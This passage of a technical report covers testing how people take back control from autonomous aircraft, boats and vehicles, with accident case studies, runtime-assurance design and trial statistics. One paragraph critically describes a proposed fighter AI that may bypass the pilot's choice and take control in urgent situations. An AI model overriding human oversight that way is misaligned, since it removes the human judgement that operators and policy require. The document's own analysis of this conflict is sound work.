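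The accounts also differ on whether the safety pilots intervened. Kohler reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, told reporters that pilots never had to take control from the AI during the earlier flights either. But Josh Wallin, who wrote the CNAS report on testing military AI, said when it came out in 2025 that many of the novel behaviours that had looked exciting in simulation "were reasons that the test pilots would shut off the autonomy", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

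Wallin was describing the move from simulation to a real aircraft, so his account does not conflict with a clean record in the later dogfights, but it is harder to reconcile with Hefron's statement about the earlier flights. The two men may have been counting different things, since a pilot who ends a test point because a manoeuvre looks wrong has shut off the AI but has not necessarily "had to" take control. The developers may then have changed the software until pilots stopped objecting. That would fit the claim in a DARPA video, reported by Breaking Defense, that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. These accounts don't include a log of the disconnects, which would be needed to settle the matter.

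### Why a safety pilot's takeovers mislead

A safety pilot is usually alert, expert and expecting trouble, and so doesn't represent well an operator in the third hour of a quiet shift. In the airspeed experiment described earlier, test pilots reacted in about half the time that airline pilots took. A fast takeover by an attentive test pilot therefore mainly shows that the disconnect works. Safety operators' attention also needs checking, because it can lapse, as it did when the Uber operator in Tempe was looking at a phone.

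Evaluators can get better evidence by having an ordinary operator handle the handoff while a separate safety operator watches and steps in only at a point the team has calculated beforehand. If an escape turn takes 6 seconds and the safety operator needs 3 to react, the decision to intervene must come at least 9 seconds, plus a margin, before the loss would occur. The ordinary operator should not be able to see or hear the safety operator, whose reactions could reveal the fault.

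Suppose the safety operator disconnects the autonomy 12 seconds after the alert, before the ordinary operator has responded. The budget was 18 seconds, so the team cannot know whether the ordinary operator would have acted in time. Under the takeover times assumed earlier, about 65 per cent of operators who had not acted by 12 seconds would still have met the deadline. Counting such runs as failures would make the design look more dangerous than it is, while leaving them out would remove many of the slowest operators from the results. The team should report them separately as interrupted runs.

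### Recording and analysing disconnects

When the safety pilot disconnects the autonomy early, the team also doesn't learn what it would have done next. Suppose a system completes 28 of 40 test points safely, breaks a limit in 2, and has the other 10 cut short by the safety pilot. Its success rate is 93 per cent if the team ignores the interrupted test points. Across all 40, the rate could be anywhere from 70 per cent, if every interrupted test point would have failed, to 95 per cent, if none would have.

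To narrow that range, the team needs a detailed record of each disconnect.

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| What ended the test point: the pilot, an automatic limit, a fault, the control room or the plan | Whether it was an unplanned takeover |
| The software version and the briefed limits | Whether two disconnects are comparable |
| The aircraft's state and its distance from each limit | How much time remained |
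| What the safety pilot expected to happen, as told soon afterwards | Whether the pilot saw danger or was only surprised |
| The autonomy's last commands | What it was trying to do |
| The time until the aircraft responded to the pilot, and until it was stable | Whether the transfer itself was safe |

Hobbs and colleagues require the aircraft to record the inputs and outputs of the neural network and its safety systems, and to alert the crew if it can't. The network can keep calculating commands after a disconnect, but they soon stop being useful because the aircraft is now following the pilot's commands.

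Two reviewers should independently sort the disconnects by cause, without knowing which software version was flying. Some disconnects will involve real danger and others only caution. Sensor noise near a limit can cause a false disconnect, and passing traffic can end a test point that was going well. The rate of disconnects may fall because the software has improved, because the pilots have got used to it, or because the briefed limits have changed.

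The team can next run a simulation from the moment of each disconnect and leave the autonomy in control. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, used this method for its test cars. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports 47 collisions and minor contacts in more than six million miles of driving, mostly with safety operators on board. Of these, 29 happened only in simulations of what would have followed if the operator had not intervened, so a count of real collisions would have missed them.

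Because the method depends on the simulator, an error that made a behaviour look promising may also make its outcome look safe. The team should therefore also simulate some test points that were not interrupted, and check that the simulated aircraft ends up where the real one did. If it doesn't, the team should report the wider range.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

The X-62A has continued to fly with AI, making 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights using live infrared sensor data, according to DefenseScoop. This partly answers the criticism that AlphaDogfight did not test perception. But the number of intercepts does not show how often a safety pilot stepped in, or why. The Aviationist (2026) reports that test pilots also fly on board during tests of missile-evasion AI so they can disengage it.

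*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a week of flights in which software blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the X-62A within its limits. The software completed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots deliberately pushed against the limits. Authority shifted from the pilot to the software in these flights, so they are not evidence of how well a person takes over from software.

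Uncrewed combat aircraft have no safety pilot on board. The Aviationist describes a video from the defence company Anduril in which staff in a control room assign tasks to its YFQ-44A, an uncrewed fighter that can patrol, return to base and land by itself. A safety operator on the ground has to disconnect the autonomy over the data link. Testers therefore need to know what the aircraft will do if the command arrives late or not at all.

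Reuters reported in August 2025 that a US Navy drone boat had stalled during a test off California and another had run into it. In an earlier test, an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized its support boat, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. Testers of uncrewed boats should confirm that a disconnect stops the engines as well as the autonomy, and that nearby crew can see that it has worked.

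Trials on land have begun to involve the soldiers who would use the machines. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes an August 2026 exercise at Fort Bragg with autonomous trucks, drone swarms and robots for clearing obstacles. A person had to authorise an anti-drone turret to fire. Oliverio explains what the equipment is for but gives no times or success rates for soldiers taking back control. The Army plans an early 2027 assessment of machines that breach minefields beyond the operator's line of sight. In that trial, evaluators could measure how long a soldier takes to regain control of a stuck vehicle and record whether the soldier knew where it was.

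## Testing what happens when no operator can take over

A handoff can fail even when the operator makes no mistake. The request may never reach the operator's station, arrive too late for any action to help, or reach an operator who is busy with another emergency. In each case, the system's fallback has to prevent the loss.

A fallback needs a start time. In the earlier example, the surveillance aircraft has to turn within 18 seconds of the alert. Suppose it waits 16 seconds for its operator and then turns away by itself. About 88 per cent of operators would have acted by then, which leaves 12 per cent of handoffs to the fallback. If the fallback works in 95 per cent of those, about 0.6 per cent of all handoffs end in forbidden airspace, compared with 9 per cent without a fallback.

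That result assumes the fallback still works during the fault that caused the handoff. A turn that relies on satellite positioning would fail under jamming, and an aircraft that hasn't detected counterfeit signals won't start its fallback. The team should test the fallback with the original fault still present.

### When the link fails

Engineers usually program an uncrewed vehicle with one or more responses to a lost data link. It might loiter for ten minutes in case the link returns, then fly home.

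| Programmed response | What can go wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | The orders are out of date | Close part of the route after cutting the link |
| Climb or loiter and wait | Fuel runs low, or several aircraft gather in one place | Cut the link late in a flight, and on several aircraft at once |
| Return to base on a stored route | The aircraft can't tell where it is | Jam the satellite signal as well as the link |
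| Land or stop | The place is unsafe | Cut the link over water, woodland or a busy road |

A link can also fail in only one direction. AFSOC, the US Air Force's special operations command, investigated the 2021 crash of an MQ-9, a large armed drone, that lost its downlink during take-off. The aircraft tended to turn left, which continued uncorrected after the downlink failed, and it crashed before leaving the ground. The team should cut the uplink alone, the downlink alone and then both, and also test a link that repeatedly drops out and recovers. Engineers can do much of this in a laboratory by connecting the radios with cables and weakening the signal, which avoids interfering with other radio users.

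### When the link returns too soon

On 22 August 2023 another MQ-9 crashed at Kanoya Air Base in Japan because its link returned halfway through the fallback. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the aircraft had just landed, and the pilot had moved the throttle lever to idle, as the procedure required.

| Time after the uplink failed | Event |
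|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The station sounds a loud beep and shows a red warning, and the aircraft sets full power to take off again |
| 9 seconds | The aircraft lifts off, with the pilot's lever still at idle |
| 15 seconds | The uplink returns, control passes to the pilot automatically, and the engine drops to idle |
| 19 seconds | The aircraft stalls |
| 26 seconds | The pilot pushes the lever fully forward and pitches the nose up steeply, which makes the stall worse |
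| 30 seconds | The aircraft hits the runway |

The fallback was working until the link came back, so a test that cut the link and never restored it would probably have recorded a successful climb.

Under the procedure for this, crews were supposed to move the throttle to match the aircraft's automatic setting, or switch off the ground transmitter so that control could not return. Investigators blamed the loss of the link and the crew's failure to follow that procedure. But the design also let control pass to a pilot who had not accepted it, with the throttle in the wrong position and four seconds left before a stall.

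To find such faults, a test team could simulate 93 runs, restoring the link at every second from 0 to 30 after the failure with the lever at idle, halfway and full. The team should then repeat the worst cases with real crews who don't know when the link will return. To pass, the aircraft should keep flying safely whatever the lever position, and the display should show who has control.

One remedy is for the aircraft to keep control until the operator has matched the throttle and confirmed. That delay could stop an operator who sees another aircraft ahead from taking control quickly enough, so the team would have to test for that too.

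More time does not always help. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released* (2022) describes the loss of a $64 million surveillance drone in North Dakota in August 2021. The pilot's workstation froze, and the drone headed home on a stored route. The pilot was supposed to disconnect the ground link before a certain point on the drone's approach but did so too late. As a result, the drone did not descend as planned and began a missed-approach route.

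A second crew then connected to the drone. They overrode its altitude when they should have sent a new route, which left the drone about 4,000 feet too high. They also didn't know how its missed-approach program worked. The drone overshot the base and crashed in a field 6.8 miles north of the runway. According to CHIRP's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation (Abridged)*, the crash happened at 7.27 a.m., 71 minutes after the workstation froze.

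A trial based on this accident would bring in a new crew partway through a fallback. Testers would ask the crew what the aircraft was going to do next before they touched the controls. If the crew couldn't answer, the display or the briefing between crews would need improvement, even if the new crew had connected quickly.

### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance can start a fallback before the vehicle breaks a limit, without waiting for a person. For the surveillance aircraft it could work as follows:

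1. **Monitor.** A separate program reads the aircraft's position, speed and heading, and the command that the autonomy wants to give. It needs its own source of position, because a false satellite position would mislead both programs.
2. **Limit.** The monitor checks whether the aircraft still has room to recover. Suppose it flies at 60 metres per second and needs 600 metres to turn. If switching takes half a second, that adds 30 metres, and a possible position error of 50 metres brings the limit to 680 metres from the boundary.
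3. **Switch.** At the limit, the monitor blocks the autonomy's command.
4. **Safe controller.** A simpler program flies a planned manoeuvre, such as a level turn onto a compass heading that leads away from the boundary.
5. **Return.** Once the aircraft is well clear, control goes back to the autonomy or to the operator. If this happened at 681 metres, control could flicker back and forth, so the return point might be 1,000 metres.

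The second step is the hardest. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman that is still at the minimum safe distance from its leader but is closing too fast to avoid a collision. A check of distance alone would class it as safe, so the monitor has to determine whether some available command could keep the aircraft safe from now on. DoD also describes defining the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states and checking it in real time as a significant challenge, because the boundary depends on many quantities at once.

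Hobbs and colleagues distinguish three designs. A switching system flies its planned manoeuvre and then returns control to the autonomy. A latched system keeps control for longer, until the vehicle meets set conditions. A filtering system changes the autonomy's command only as much as needed to keep the vehicle safe.

A filter for a robotic truck approaching an obstacle shows the mathematics. Let h be the distance to the line where the truck must stop. The filter enforces

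dh/dt ≥ −αh

which means that the truck may approach the line no faster than α times the remaining distance. With α at 0.2 per second, a truck driving at 10 metres per second can keep its speed until it is 50 metres away. At 25 metres the filter allows 5 metres per second, and at 5 metres only 1. The truck never has to brake harder than 2 metres per second squared. Doubling α would let it keep full speed until 25 metres, but it would then have to brake at 4 metres per second squared, which might be impossible on wet gravel.

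### Late switches, needless switches and bad starting points

To test for late switching, the team makes recovery harder until it fails. The team can start runs closer to the limit, increase the speed, load the truck more heavily or delay the sensor readings. If the truck stops in time on dry tarmac but slides past the line on gravel, the limit has to allow for gravel.

To test for needless switching, the team needs runs in which the vehicle passes close to the limit but remains safe. After each switch, the team can rerun the simulation with the monitor turned off. If the vehicle stays within safe bounds, the switch was needless. Moving the limit outward reduces late switches but causes more needless ones, so the report should give both rates for the same setting. For example, a monitor with no late switches in 100 dangerous runs is less impressive if it also switched needlessly in 40 of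 100 safe runs.

When a switch to the safe controller ends with a person taking over, the aircraft may be slow, steeply banked or close to the ground. The team can record the aircraft's state at the end of many simulated recoveries, then start operator trials from the most difficult of those states. Half the operators could receive control immediately and half after ten seconds of steady flight. If the second group does much better, the safe controller should hold the aircraft steady for longer before it returns control.

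DoD points out that the monitor makes the system more complex, uses computing power and adds verification work. A team should therefore test the monitor as a product in its own right, including its failure paths.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter is a form of runtime assurance with a long service record. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the software pulls it up. The pilot doesn't have to act but can override the software, according to Defence Blog.

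The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count has a date, so the difference may be one later rescue. The laboratory also attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying into the ground and claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74 per cent of all F-16 fatalities.

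The rescues are strong evidence that the system works when a pilot cannot act. But the number of rescues does not give a success rate, because it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and unnecessary pull-ups.

Needless pull-ups are a problem for fighter pilots, who sometimes fly low on purpose. Air Combat Command's design rule is that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. A pilot would have a reason to switch the system off if it kept interrupting attack runs. A fair test therefore includes deliberate low passes over hills as well as dives that would end in a crash.

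Popular Science describes two rescues over the Nevada Test and Training Range, after the pilots lost consciousness under high g-forces. The software took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and about 4,000 in the other. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft. A request to take over could not have saved them, because both were unconscious when the software took over.

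A rescued pilot may still be unconscious or confused when the pull-up ends. Testers could simulate a pilot who gives no input for another 30 seconds, and one who wakes and pushes the stick the wrong way. In the first case the aircraft might start to descend again, and the system would have to recover it a second time.

The Air Force has a similar system for avoiding midair collisions and plans to combine the two. The combined system will need tests in which the hazards conflict, such as a dive towards a hillside with another aircraft directly above. Each system could pass its own tests and still steer the aircraft into the danger the other was built to avoid.

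### One operator, eight aircraft

An operator who supervises several vehicles may be unavailable to one because another requested help first, even when the workload looks light. Suppose eight aircraft each request help 0.5 times an hour, and each request takes 3 minutes. The operator receives four requests an hour and spends 12 minutes handling them.

While the operator helps one aircraft, any of the other seven may also request help. The expected number of requests in those 3 minutes is 7 × 0.5 × 3/60, or 0.175. If the requests are independent, the chance of at least one is

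1 − e^(−0.175) ≈ 0.16

About one request in six therefore overlaps with another, which amounts to two or three requests in a four-hour shift. If the operator has 18 seconds to take over the second aircraft, they will usually have to abandon the first to save the second.

Jamming makes the requests arrive together. If all eight aircraft lose their satellite signal at once, the operator has 24 minutes of work, so the average aircraft waits 10.5 minutes for help and the last waits 21. Under the independent model, the chance that the other seven aircraft would all call during the same 3 minutes is about 6 in a trillion.

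The average request rate would not reveal the problem. If jamming struck once every 100 hours, it would add 8 requests to the usual 400, an increase of 2 per cent. A trial that scattered requests at random could run for months without producing the most important case.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused this kind of surge among driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but the spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some replies and added to the congestion.

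According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, officials were told at a later public hearing that at least three Waymo cars had hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. The surge also slowed Waymo's responses on its hotline for emergency crews.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to set rules for how companies use remote operation. Both point to how many staff there are and how they work, which tests of a single car would not cover.

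Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order. That would be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Drones could have the same problem if eight of them lost their links and flew to the same loiter point.

A jamming test for the eight aircraft should trigger every request within a few seconds. Evaluators would record which aircraft the operator helped first, whether it had the least time left, and what happened to those still waiting. They could then repeat the test with a display that groups the alerts under their common cause and lets the operator send one heading to all the aircraft. If this display reduced the work from 24 minutes to one, it might help more than a second operator.

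To find a safe number of aircraft, the team can test two, then four, then eight, with separate runs for scattered requests and for jamming. Results from a pilot flying with one extra vehicle are of limited use for this. In the simulator study by Paul and colleagues, for example, participants flew a fighter while using information from an AI-driven drone, but the researchers did not vary the number of drones.

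### Sharing control during a fault

A designer can also avoid a full handoff by letting the automation keep flying while a person helps it. Eraslan and colleagues compare three arrangements. In the first, the pilot takes over completely. In the second, the pilot supervises and adjusts the autopilot. In the third, the pilot and the automation push on the same stick, and the pilot can overrule the automation by pushing harder. The researchers tested the first two with a laptop and an ordinary joystick.

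In the takeover experiment, 15 people followed a moving target on a screen after a severe fault changed how the simulated aircraft responded. The researchers compared an immediate alert, a late one, and one that came when the autopilot's remaining control capacity began to change abnormally.

| Severe fault | Delay before the alert | Average tracking error | Disturbance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate alert | 0 seconds | 354 | 82 |
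| Alert based on control capacity | 1.1 seconds | 348 | 26 |
| Late alert | 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 |
| Autopilot alone | No alert | 478 | Not reported |

People did better than the autopilot alone. The capacity-based and immediate alerts gave almost the same tracking error, and the difference was well within the uncertainty.

The capacity-based alert has a clearer advantage on the disturbance score, which the researchers used to judge how smooth the transfer was. But the score compares tracking error in the 10 seconds before the fault with the 10 seconds after it. With the late alert, people took control 6.6 seconds after the fault, so for most of that time the score measured the error of an autopilot struggling with the fault. In a second experiment, with a milder fault and only three people, those given the late alert took over after about 11 seconds, when the scoring period had already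 ended. A test of smoothness should start measuring when the person takes control.

The second arrangement is closer to real sharing of control. Ten people from the first experiment supervised an autopilot flying a simulated F-16 through two failures, which left the control surfaces with 20 per cent and then 15 per cent of their normal effect. Participants used the joystick's throttle lever to choose a number from 1 to 20. A higher number kept more control capacity in reserve but made the aircraft follow the commanded path less closely.

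The shared system followed its path better than three autopilots working alone, and two of the autopilots failed to respond properly to the second failure. But the comparison overstates the human contribution, because participants had learned good settings for each level of damage in training, while the most similar autopilot used a fixed setting of 50, far outside their range. The best results also depended on a damage estimate that the computer supplied. A fairer test would give the autopilot a simple rule for choosing the setting and have people estimate the damage themselves.

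Sharing control still has a practical advantage over a handoff, because the aircraft keeps flying if the person does nothing. The operator of the jammed surveillance aircraft might only have to tell the autopilot to ignore the satellite signal and steer by compass. Tests of shared control should include an operator who gives no input, one who gives the worst possible input, and one whose input arrives several seconds late.

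### Should designers remove urgent handoffs?

The case for automating the response instead of handing over control is strongest when there are only seconds to act. The MQ-9 at Kanoya stalled four seconds after control returned to its pilot, and the unconscious F-16 pilots could not respond at all. Better training and displays can help operators respond faster, but they can't make people respond reliably within two or three seconds after hours of quiet monitoring. Bainbridge's advice to provide an automatic response to such fast failures still holds.

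However, if the fallback is for every jammed aircraft to fly home, an enemy needs only a transmitter to end a mission. Suppose operators handle 100 jamming attacks, and 91 aircraft continue their missions while 9 are lost. An automatic return might save 99 aircraft, but all 100 missions would end early. That is acceptable for routine photography, but perhaps not for soldiers who need the video during a firefight. Waiting 16 seconds for the operator before turning away, as in the first example, would save most of the aircraft and let most missions continue.

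Fallbacks can also fail in situations their designers did not foresee, as the autonomous helicopter system Costello studied did. Removing the human operator makes sense only if the fallback outperforms operators in the same difficult scenarios, including some its developers have never seen.

Decisions to use force are different because a fallback would remove the human judgement that American policy requires. Paul and colleagues describe an AI system for sharing tasks with fighter pilots that normally gives priority to human oversight. In urgent situations, it may let the AI bypass the pilot's choice and take control directly. They also call keeping a human in the loop a fundamental requirement of collaborative air combat, but the system cannot meet that requirement if it takes control when there is no time to ask the pilot.

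For many weapons, holding fire solves the problem. A loitering munition that loses its link can break off its attack. It may lose the target, but the decision to attack stays with a person. A ship with a missile ten seconds away, however, may not survive if its defences hold fire. A person then has to exercise judgement earlier, by deciding when to switch the system on, which area it covers and what it may fire at. Evaluators can test that earlier decision by showing commanders a series of radar pictures and asking which objects the system would engage. A commander who wrongly expects the system not to shoot down an airliner has not made an informed decision to switch it on.

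## Working out how many runs are enough

A small trial can go perfectly by luck. If one operator in ten would lose the surveillance aircraft in service, a trial of 20 operators would have a 12 per cent chance of showing no failures. Before the trial, the test team therefore has to define success and work out how many runs it needs.

### What counts as a success

A run succeeds only if the operator acts within the time budget, the action is correct and the aircraft recovers safely. In the running example, the operator has 18 seconds to act, and the aircraft must then reach a safe course without crossing the boundary or coming too close to other traffic.

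Separate pass rates for these three conditions can hide failures. If 57 of 60 runs meet each condition, each pass rate is 95 per cent. But if the failures all occur in different runs, nine runs fail and the success rate is 85 per cent.

Road data show that danger can grow after a person takes over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* examined 2,031 takeovers on real roads in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when its driver assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before.

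The test plan should also state which runs the team may exclude. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) excluded 47 of 513 takeovers, 31 of them because of incomplete questionnaires or hardware faults. In the other 16, drivers took control before the request or forgot to press the button that switched modes. Forgetting the button is a failure in a handoff test, although excluding such runs may be reasonable in a study of driving behaviour. If all 16 were failures, they would make up 3.3 per cent of the 482 runs left after excluding the other 31, or two-thirds of the failures that a 95 per cent success requirement allows.

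### How many runs without a failure

If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is pⁿ. To show a success rate of at least p with 95 per cent confidence, the team needs enough runs to make that chance 5 per cent or less:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(p), rounded up

For a 95 per cent success rate this gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59 runs, and for 99 per cent it gives 299. Jose (2023), writing for quality engineers, calls the rule the success run theorem and also gets 59.

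Here, 95 per cent confidence means that a design with a true success rate of 95 per cent or less has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance that a design that passes is good enough also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the trial, so it may not be 95 per cent.

If the plan allows one failure, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one:

pⁿ + n(1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

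The team now needs 93 runs to demonstrate a 95 per cent success rate. The table extends the calculation and shows how often two better designs would pass.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed to show 95% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 98% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 63% | 93% |

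A programme that plans only the shortest trial, of 59 runs, would reject a design with a 98 per cent success rate seven times in ten, even though that design comfortably meets the requirement.

The team has to choose a row before the trial starts. If it plans 59 runs, sees one failure and adds 34 more to reach 93, it has given itself two chances to pass, and a design with a true rate of exactly 95 per cent would pass about 7.5 per cent of the time. DoD recommends sequential testing, in which earlier results shape later tests, but the rule for stopping has to allow for the extra chances.

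A small trial can prove little. In the 24-operator plan described earlier, if every operator succeeded in the first unexpected handoff, the trial would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the true success rate is at least 88 per cent. With the invented result of 18 successes, that lower bound would fall to about 57 per cent.

### Why repeated runs count for less

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but ten handoffs by the same operator are not, because a slow operator tends to be slow every time. The within-person correlation measures how alike one person's runs are. A value of 0 means they are no more alike than runs by different people, and a value of 1 means each person gets the same result every time.

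*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, which deals with students taught in groups, gives the usual adjustment, called the design effect. With m runs per person and a correlation of ρ, it is

1 + ρ(m − 1)

Suppose 12 operators each handle ten handoffs, and the correlation is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 9, or 2.8, so the 120 runs give about as much information as 43 independent ones. If none of the runs failed, a team treating them as independent would claim a success rate of at least 97.5 per cent. Using 43 runs instead lowers that figure to about 93 per cent, although the adjustment is only approximate when there are few or no failures.

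More runs by the same operators soon add little. With 20 handoffs each, the 12 operators would provide the equivalent of 50 independent runs, and with 50 each, about 56. That equivalent could never exceed 12 / 0.2, or 60, however many handoffs they did. Recruiting five more operators at ten handoffs each would help more than doubling the number of handoffs by the original 12.

### What a mixed model does

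A mixed model lets the team analyse repeated runs without assuming they are independent. It treats each takeover time as the sum of an average for the test condition, an adjustment for the operator, and variation from run to run. It is called mixed because it combines effects that are the same for everyone, such as the wording of an alert, with effects that differ between people.

Suppose the average takeover time is 8 seconds. Individual operators' averages have a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and each operator's runs have a standard deviation of 4 seconds around that operator's average. Squaring these gives variances of 4 and 16. The correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between operators, which is 4/20, or 0.2.

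If an operator averages 12 seconds over two runs, the model estimates their true average at 9.3 seconds, because two slow runs could easily be bad luck. If the average is still 12 seconds after ten runs, the estimate rises to 10.9. For pass or fail results, a similar model estimates each operator's odds of success.

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) used a mixed model to study failures that gave no alert. Twenty volunteers in a driving simulator each completed 192 trials in which an automated car began to drift off a bend. The researchers measured how much time the driver had left, on taking over, before the car would leave its lane. About 61 per cent of the predicted spread in that margin came from variation within the same driver and 35 per cent from differences between drivers, so removing the slowest people from a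 unit would leave much of the spread.

Those shares suggest that 0.2 may be too low, although they are not a correlation. At 0.35, the 120 runs in the earlier example would count as only 29.

In the same experiment, a listening task reduced drivers' average safety margin by only about 0.1 seconds. But in a failure that would take the car out of its lane in 2 seconds, the predicted share of drivers who would leave the lane rose from 1.3 to 4.4 per cent. Mole and colleagues treat these rates as a lower bound because the participants were staff and students at one university and knew that failures were coming.

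### Runs in which nobody took over

Leaving out runs in which nobody took over makes the operators' performance look better than it was. A survival curve includes those runs by tracking the share of operators who have not yet taken effective action at each moment. The name comes from medicine, where the event being tracked is often death.

An operator who has not acted after 18 seconds has failed. When a safety operator interrupts a run early, the team knows only that the takeover would have taken longer than the run lasted, and statisticians call the recorded time censored.

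The table follows 20 operators in an invented trial. Any interruption comes at the end of the interval.

| Time after the alert | Operators still waiting at the start | Take effective action | Interrupted | Estimated share who have not acted by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 seconds | 20 | 6 | 0 | 14/20 = 70% |
| 6 to 10 seconds | 14 | 7 | 1 | 70% × 7/14 = 35% |
| 10 to 14 seconds | 6 | 2 | 1 | 35% × 4/6 = 23% |
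| 14 to 18 seconds | 3 | 1 | 0 | 23% × 2/3 = 16% |

In the Kaplan–Meier method used here, each row multiplies the previous share by the proportion of waiting operators who still did not act. This gives an estimate that 84 per cent of operators act in time. Leaving out everyone without a takeover time would give 16 successes out of 16.

The method assumes that interrupted operators would have acted about as soon as the others who had not yet acted by then. That assumption would be wrong if the safety operator stepped in mainly when someone looked lost. As with early disconnects in a live trial, the team should also report the full range, from 80 per cent if both interrupted operators would have failed to 90 per cent if both would have succeeded.

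The same caution applies to road data. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* estimates that 75.5 per cent of the closing conflicts were resolved within five seconds of the assistance switching off. But tracking of the car ahead was sometimes lost in the recordings, and the paper warns that these gaps may have depended on the traffic.

Short trials also produce censored times. Mole and colleagues saw a takeover in only 85.6 per cent of the trials they analysed, partly because each trial lasted 15 seconds and some drifts were too gentle to need a response within that time. They kept the other trials in the model as censored results.

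To compare several conditions at once, a team can use a Cox model, which estimates how much each condition raises or lowers the chance that someone who has not yet acted will act in the next moment. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) applied one to drivers' reaction times and found that people who had experienced a control transition before were more likely to respond safely, meaning only that they reacted within 3.55 seconds.

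### Spreading the runs over conditions

In a designed experiment, the team chooses the combination of conditions in each run so that the same run can help answer several questions. Suppose a team wants to study six conditions with two values each, such as a short or long shift and a specific or vague alert, which makes 64 possible combinations. A standard design uses 16 of them, chosen so that each value appears in eight and each pair of values from two different conditions appears together in four. With four operators per combination, or 64 in total, the team can compare 32 operators with the other 32 on every condition.

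The smaller design cannot separate all the joint effects. If a long shift makes a vague alert especially dangerous, the result might look the same as a joint effect of a slow data link and a second emergency. The team would need extra runs to tell the two apart.

DoD regulations require scientific methods of this kind. The department's guidebook recommends designed experiments, to get the most information from each run, and Bayesian statistics, which update existing knowledge with new results. It also calls for statisticians and subject experts to work with the test engineers from early in development.

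The guidebook defines coverage as the range of conditions in which people understand how the system behaves. Weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action can combine in billions to trillions of ways. At one run per second, a trillion runs would take about 32,000 years. DoD distinguishes this kind of coverage from code coverage, the share of the software that a test executes. A test in clear weather could run every line of the handoff software without showing how it behaves under jamming.

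The guidebook recommends doing the boundary search in large batches of fast simulations and saving the expensive runs for cases near the line between success and failure. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but it overrepresents difficult cases, so the overall success rate no longer reflects how the system would perform in an ordinary month of flying.

### Combining simulated and live results

Adding live runs to simulated ones makes sense only if operators succeed equally often in both. Suppose operators succeed in 57 of 60 simulated handoffs but only 7 of 10 live ones. The combined rate is 64 of 70, or 91 per cent, which hides the poor live result. If the live success rate were 95 per cent, as in the simulator, the chance of three or more failures in ten runs would be only about 1 per cent. The team should look for what the simulator left out before combining the results.

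Agreement between simulated and live results is weak evidence of a simulator's accuracy when there are just ten live runs. If the live success rate were only 80 per cent, those runs would still produce nine or ten successes 38 per cent of the time, so a team could easily conclude that an inaccurate simulator was accurate.

One Bayesian approach gives simulated runs less weight than live ones. If each counts as a quarter of a live run, the 60 simulated handoffs count as 15, with 14.25 successes. Adding the live results gives 21.25 successes out of 25, or 85 per cent. The estimate would be 70 per cent with no weight on the simulated runs and 91 per cent with full weight. The choice of a quarter is a judgement, so the team should set it in the test plan and report how the estimate changes with other weights.

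DoD suggests analysing simulated and live data together to find where they disagree, and comparing their spread as well as their averages. The spread matters for handoffs because a simulator could reproduce the typical takeover time but miss the slowest operators. If several live runs come from the same person, the team also has to adjust for that.

### The rate in a trial and the rate in service

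A trial often gives each condition the same number of runs, but some conditions occur more often in service than others. In this invented example, the success rates stay the same and only the mix of faults changes.

| Fault | Success rate | Share of test runs | Share in peacetime | Share in a war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite signal lost, good data link | 98% | One third | 90% | 10% |
| Satellite signal lost, delayed data link | 90% | One third | 9% | 40% |
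| Counterfeit satellite signals | 60% | One third | 1% | 50% |
| **Overall success rate** | | **83%** | **97%** | **76%** |

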